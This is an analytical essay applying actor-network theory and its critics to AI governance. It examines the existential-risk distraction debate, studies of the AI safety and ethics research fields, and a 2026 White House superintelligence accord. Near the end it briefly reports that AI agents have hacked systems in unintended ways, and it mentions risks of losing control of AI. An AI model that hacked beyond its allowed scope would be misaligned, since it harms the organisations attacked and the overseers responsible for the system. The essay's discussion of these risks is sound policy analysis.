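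For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would divert attention from present harms. For example, investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, the opposite of what the argument predicts. They also deny that attention is always zero-sum, since a rule that addresses a present harm may also reduce a future danger. They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", but grant that some distraction may occur, since someone worried about bias may want developers to spend time cleaning training data, which someone worried about catastrophe may consider ineffective.

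One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. But readers can check the examples, which do refute the claim that politicians have ignored present harms. They don't show how much more politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. One example, President Biden's executive order on AI, covered bias and fraud, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025 on the ground that such policies held back American innovation. Governments can evidently lose interest in present harms for reasons unrelated to worries about extinction.

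The most serious form of distraction would be a nondecision of the kind Bachrach and Baratz described. A committee might spend its year on superintelligence, so nobody drafts a bill on the models used to detect benefit fraud. A researcher couldn't detect this from a survey of the public or a list of the bills that passed. As in Crenson's study of the steel towns, they would need a comparison, perhaps between two similar legislatures, only one of which had spent much time on AI catastrophe.

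### Two research fields

If the same researchers worked on both problems, more work on one could easily mean less on the other. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed AI safety research. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work up to 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following leads from 11 influential ones, and kept 383 after screening. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as corrupted pictures that cause image classifiers to fail. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems, and only some papers in that group directly discussed existential risk.

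Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research is much broader than its association with extinction suggests. Some of that breadth comes from their search for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", though they excluded papers without a clear safety motive. They also left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of catastrophe happens. This kind of breadth does little for either absent group, since a better classifier for blurred pictures would not have helped the Dutch parents and may not help anyone in 2200.

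In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then narrowed them to 6,442 using 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and then a language model. About 45% of the remaining papers used only safety keywords, 46% used only ethics keywords, and the rest used both. They reported that 83.1% of collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers stayed within one field.

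The 83.1% figure seems to describe only the 2,236 authors who stuck to one field. The other 51% were "mixed", with papers that used both sets of keywords. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations, and 68.2% of ethics researchers', were within their own field. These two percentages yield exactly 83.1% overall if the calculation leaves out every tie to a mixed author. The single-field authors are still more separated than chance would predict, since random pairing would put only about half of their collaborations within a field.

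Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of this concentration comes from how researchers collaborate generally. The share of safety–ethics pairs linked by five or fewer steps of co-authorship is better evidence of separation. It was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels.

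None of this shows that either field takes anything from the other, because researchers who never write papers together may have separate funders or compete for the same ones. They can also want the same things. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) find significant overlap in the outcomes the two sides hope for.

### When the grounds for counting people conflict

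*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without arbitrary distinctions between kinds of work. That is sensible, but people still have to agree on what counts as merit. They might consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, how many people it would affect, and whether anyone could have consulted them.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster rockets, had warned the day before that cold could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected angrily in a conference call that did not include the astronauts, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

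| Absent people | Likelihood of harm | Severity | Number | Could anyone have consulted them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch parents | Certain, since it happened | Debt and false accusation | Tens of thousands | Yes |
| *Challenger* crew | About 1 in 100 according to engineers, 1 in 100,000 according to managers | Death | Seven | Yes |
| People alive during an AI catastrophe | Disputed | Up to death | Up to eight billion | Yes, those alive now |
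| People born later | Disputed | A much worse life, or no life at all | Possibly trillions | No |

The Dutch parents come first if harms are weighed by likelihood, and last in the table if they are weighed by severity. Price would give severity a lot of weight. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the species. The comparison is rough, because airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and humanity can't be lost more than once. His rule can also only help decide whether a danger deserves attention, not how much money it should get when the Dutch parents need help from the same budget.

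The number of people at stake can outweigh the other grounds for counting them. Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. The first would certainly spare 100,000 people a false accusation of fraud. The second would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone by one in 100,000. Counting only people alive now, the second would save 80,000 lives on average. Ministers could reasonably disagree about which to choose, especially if they doubted the estimate. If they also counted 1.3 trillion future births, the average would rise to about 13 million lives, and the people spared a false accusation would hardly affect the decision. An auditor could check whether the first programme had worked, but nobody could confirm that the second had reduced the risk by that much.

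If someone could have consulted the people affected, that supports their claim to be heard, which is different from a claim to more of the budget. Officials wronged the Dutch parents by not listening to them, and NASA should arguably have told the astronauts about the seals, but nobody wrongs the unborn by failing to ask them. The unborn may need more protection because nobody can ask them, much as a young child may need a court-appointed guardian, though a guardian answers to the court and eventually to the child.

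Consulting the living can also leave the unborn worse off. An astronaut who knew about the seals might have accepted the danger to her own life. A citizens' panel that accepted a small chance of an AI catastrophe in return for new medicines would also be accepting it for its members' grandchildren. If the panel refused, it would be deciding for patients too ill to attend, who might die without those medicines.

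## Which additions to the method would correct these omissions?

Someone has to notice that people are absent before anyone can weigh their claims. Star, Law and Bowker all doubted that following the actors was a good way to find absent people, and other researchers have proposed more specific remedies. Some need only small changes to ANT, while the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's would require abandoning one of its main principles.

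### People whom others discuss

The American sociologist Adele Clarke worked, like Star, in a tradition that studies how groups negotiate what things mean. In *The Many Faces of RU486* (1993), she and Theresa Montini studied the dispute over a French abortion pill. Manufacturers, doctors, politicians and campaigners on both sides made claims about the women who would take it, but those women had little part in the argument. Clarke called people in this position implicated actors. In *Situational Analysis* (2005), she divided them into those who are present but ignored or silenced by more powerful people, and those who are absent and appear only in other people's descriptions.

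Clarke's researcher first lists everyone and everything that might matter in a situation, including the silent, and then asks who shaped the outcome. This gives up Callon's rule that the actors decide who is in the account. The loss is small, because Callon had already described what Clarke calls implicated actors, people whom others speak for. The three researchers in his study told everyone what the fishermen of St Brieuc wanted. Callon recorded those claims, and Clarke would also have asked the fishermen. The term helps less with people nobody mentions, such as the women infected by their partners before officials recognised that this was happening.

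### How a group loses its place

Vasilis Galis and Francis Lee stayed closer to ANT in *A Sociology of Treason* (2014). They studied how Greek disability organisations tried to influence the early construction of the Athens Metro between 1991 and 1993, and how the government kept them out of the design process. Galis and Lee gave each of Callon's four steps an opposite, so that one study could follow how some actors gain allies and others lose them. They treated powerlessness as something people produce, as Callon and Latour had treated power.

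This gives up only the habit of telling the story from the builders' side. It also fits what happened later. The stations that opened in 2000 had lifts, so it would have been wrong to describe a permanent "powerless group". But the vocabulary needs a group that tried to get in, so it would have little to describe in a town like Gary, where for years hardly anyone tried.

### Research that nobody did

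In *Undone Science* (2010), Scott Frickel, David Hess and four colleagues described research that goes unfunded, unfinished or ignored even though social movements or civil society groups think it worth doing. In one case, people living beside petrochemical plants in Louisiana used cheap buckets to collect air when the smell was bad. The official standards mostly limited average pollution over much longer periods, so a sample taken over a few minutes could not show that a plant had broken them. There was too little research on how short bursts of pollution affected people.

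A researcher who calls this science undone is claiming that it should have been done, a judgment that Callon's neutral observer is not allowed to make. The idea helps researchers identify some missing evidence, but it covers only research that somebody has asked for. Like Bachrach and Baratz's rule about grievances in their work on nondecisions, it therefore misses questions that nobody thought to ask.

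### Feenberg's structures

In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg accepts that people can design technologies in different ways, but complains that ANT reduces power to "an ever receding list of networked actors." He thinks this fails for capitalism, which he regards as a structure that governs how much power actors can get. Like the realists, he wants researchers to use structure in their explanations as well as explain how it arises.

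He uses two main concepts. Operational autonomy is managers' freedom to make technical choices without answering to the people those choices affect. The technical code is the point at which social demands become technical requirements. Managers choose among the designs that look efficient to them. Many of those designs, such as machines that let unskilled workers replace craftsmen, give managers more control, which leaves them freer to choose the next design. This can happen even if every decision is rational and nobody is greedy or prejudiced, so it also describes Winner's tomato harvester well.

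One objection is that Soviet factories were also run from above, though they had no capitalists. Feenberg answers that the Soviets imported Western machinery and management methods, and that the hierarchy came with them. That is plausible, but Soviet managers had their own reasons for wanting obedient workers, and a theory that can explain both systems this way is hard to test. Feenberg also says he cannot argue for a structural account of capitalism in the essay, and relies on the conclusions of most social science since Adam Smith. An ANT researcher who adopted his approach would have to give up the principle that structure is a result and never a cause.

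### What the signatories put on paper

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The company signatories were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and five chief executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

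The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord, which lists four "layers of controls and audits". Each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and stop them from hacking, and have an internal team check whether this works. It should also bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive everyone's reports.

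An analyst using plain ANT would find all of this, and would handle the wording well. *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a Homeland Security News Wire essay by a former government negotiator, points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, but use "will" for a promise to meet regularly. This reading is slightly too harsh, because the pact's closing lines add that the companies "are committed to doing this". The auditors' contracts and the committees' minutes would be better evidence of what the signatories meant.

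A researcher also needs to compare the text with press reports. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, reported that the companies had committed to embedding outside experts in their development process. The published layers require an outside auditor or evaluator, but not an embedded one. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised embedded evaluators separately, earlier in September, so a researcher who relied on Sanger would attribute two companies' promise to all six.

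Following the actors since September shows the promise becoming firmer. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. At first nothing gave it a part in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Less than two weeks later, Clayton said the task force had agreed on a protocol for making sure the companies implemented the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). On 3 December officials and the six companies set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies would also "aim"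 to have their board committees meet by the January date. CNA mentions no penalty for missing these dates, but critics who called the accord empty in October were judging an earlier version of the arrangement.

### Who did not sign

Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Alex Karp of Palantir attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. All three companies had signed the voluntary pledges that President Biden obtained in 2023. An ANT researcher would find these men on the guest list, but would have to interview them to learn whether they had declined to sign or nobody had asked them to.

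Other people with a stake in the accord were further from the room.

| Affected party | Place in the accord | Would following the signatories lead to them? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses that deploy the models | Covered by the phrase "training and deploying frontier models" | Yes, through sales contracts | Whether any have adopted the four layers |
| Organisations that AI agents have hacked | Implied by the clause on hacking | Yes, through incident reports | Whether they asked for anything, such as prompt notice |
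| The public | People whose trust companies should build | Only as a phrase | What people want when someone asks them |
| People outside the United States | "The world" | Only as a phrase | Whether their governments sought a part |
| Workers whose jobs AI may change | None | Perhaps, if a signatory discussed jobs | Whether unions asked to take part, and what they have won elsewhere |

The public is an implicated actor in Clarke's second sense, because the signatories mention it and say what it needs but do not give it a role. The psychologist Gary Marcus made the same point more rudely in the Nautilus article *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, where he paraphrased one of the signatories' promises as "We agree not to give the public a voice."

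In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026), Trump instructed the task force to deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. Labour unions are not on his list. Records of the task force's meetings would show whether it consulted any of these groups.

Polls can partly fill the gap. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He is campaigning for such rules, so a researcher would want to see the original questions. Polls also limit people to questions that somebody else has chosen.

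Using Galis and Lee's approach, a researcher would look for people who had tried to take part in the accord. One trace is ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which the advocacy group published in September. The coalition argued that the public and Congress needed to see the administration's framework for reviewing advanced models. The letter proves that people asked to see a related policy. To show that somebody had kept them out of the accord, the researcher would need evidence that they had sought a part in it, and that an official had read their request and either refused it or left it unanswered for a long time.

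### What the signatories left out

Earlier in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. The accord Amodei signed does not mention this. Plain ANT would catch the omission, because a researcher following Amodei would read his essay. The same researcher might miss *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), which called for a ban six days before the signing. No signatory needed to engage with Miotti, so the researcher would have to search the wider debate to find the proposal.

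The omission of Amodei's idea is consistent with several explanations. Trump may have had it removed because he opposes a slowdown, which he argues would benefit China. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits accusing the companies of coordinating to "pace" development, so a cautious lawyer could have advised against putting the word in a joint document. Or perhaps nobody proposed the idea that day. Evidence of suppression would be a draft with a deleted sentence, or a participant who remembered the argument.

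The 2023 pledges provide a comparison, as East Chicago did for Gary. The companies promised then to publish reports on what their systems could do and where they failed, and to give priority to research on bias and privacy. The four layers of 2026 contain neither promise. A researcher therefore has a reason to ask about published reports and bias before the many other things that one page leaves out. The comparison doesn't show why the promises are missing. The signatories might simply have thought that their existing reports were enough.

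Research can be missing as well as promises. At its first meeting, the task force asked the President's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. RedState's account does not mention jobs or competition. These hardly count as undone science, because economists and groups such as the AI Now Institute already study them. A better candidate is a way to test whether a company's controls are "robust". The accord doesn't define that word, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have not agreed on a single method of testing. An ANT researcher would notice the problem as soon as two auditors used different tests. The standards due in January may supply a method. Otherwise, the research will count as undone in Frickel and Hess's sense only if somebody outside has asked for it.

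### Powers that no signatory has used

The accord has no legal penalties, so its supporters have to explain why companies would comply. Townhall's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026) argues that the market will enforce it, because a company that releases unsafe AI will face lawsuits and lose customers. This argument relies on unexercised power, which depends on how easily customers could replace the supplier and whether they would learn about a failed audit. The auditors report to the company's own board committee, and none of the four layers requires them to publish the results.

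The signatories have powers they have not used. A company could dismiss an auditor who criticised it, and Nvidia could refuse to sell chips to a developer that ignored its auditor, though no clause requires it to. A researcher using ANT alone would find the contracts behind these options, but on Latour's 1986 argument the options would not count as power until someone acted on them. The researcher would also want to know whether auditors can be dismissed without cause, and what happened to auditors in other industries who gave unfavourable reports.

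Trump's veto is the clearest example, since it can shape a bill before anyone drafts it. Wiblin puts the Democrats at 250 or more of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate after the November elections. If all of them supported an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, but 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto. Wiblin thinks winning that many votes might mean weakening the rules until they were not especially useful. Researchers could compare successive drafts and interview the staff who wrote them to find out whether legislators had weakened a bill for that reason.

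Feenberg's concepts suggest a different omission. The team and the committee belong to the company, and the company engages the auditor, so the accord leaves the company's managers with most of their operational autonomy. According to the opening lines, companies should also make sure that their technology "behaves as intended", which means as its developers intend. A system that replaced thousands of clerks exactly as planned would meet this standard. The standard is a good example of a technical code, and a researcher who looked only for faulty models would probably miss it. But engineers in any economy want machines to work as designed. To blame capitalism, Feenberg would need to show that public or non-profit developers, answering to different people, had defined safety differently.

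### What the accord is meant to prevent

The signatories name several dangers, so an analyst using plain ANT would find those too. One of them, AI systems hacking in unintended ways, has already happened, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases. Nautilus, citing Axios, reports that companies and security researchers are investigating thousands of problematic incidents. To calculate a rate, we would also need to know how many times agents ran without trouble and how likely the investigators were to notice trouble when it occurred.

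A 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of biological threats. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. That rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory. These forecasts are opinions about something that has never happened. Better evidence would include trials that test whether the safeguards stop determined users.

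The accord covers safeguards on models but also has no role for the companies that make synthetic DNA. A researcher following the six signatories would have little reason to visit these companies, but would find them quickly by working back from the feared epidemic to everyone who could interrupt it.

The accord's four layers leave out the danger of people permanently losing control of AI, on which expert estimates differ widely. They also leave out the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues described, which no audit of one company's model would detect.

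### When to stop, and what the defenders would say

Almost everyone alive has some stake in AI, so a list of absent parties could have no clear end. Clarke took a stopping rule from her own tradition: the researcher stops when further work no longer changes the list in important ways. This rule saves time, but its result depends on where the researcher has looked.

A stricter rule would leave out any group whose presence could not plausibly have changed a line of the document. Hairdressers would probably have asked for nothing beyond what the general public would, so they need no separate entry. Workers threatened with replacement might well have asked for specific protections. After their 2023 strike, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI. An employment contract is a different sort of document, but this one shows that workers can change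 the terms when they take part. The rule still needs judgement, especially for future people, because we cannot ask them what they would have changed.

A defender of ANT would object that these additions bring back the ready-made categories that Callon and Latour worked to get rid of. Researchers who start with "workers", "the public" and "industry" will find those groups, each with the interests they expected. The accord gives this objection some support, because anyone who began with industry on one side and the public on the other would have trouble placing Amodei, who runs one of the companies and asked for both regulation and a slowdown.

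The objection applies most strongly to Feenberg, who starts with capitalism and uses it to explain designs. It hardly applies to Galis and Lee, because they treat weakness as an outcome too. Clarke and the researchers on undone science fall in between. Their categories do little harm if the researcher treats them as guesses and drops any that the evidence doesn't support. If interviews showed that programmers at the six companies feared for their jobs while nurses did not, "workers" would be too broad a category, and the researcher should split it.

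Defenders of ANT also have to start with categories. Someone who studies the accord by following its signatories has already accepted the White House's list of who mattered. Callon made the same kind of choice when he started with three marine researchers, and he said so. A researcher who adds the unions and the DNA companies assumes that they mattered too, and an ANT study can test that assumption by asking what each of them tried to do.
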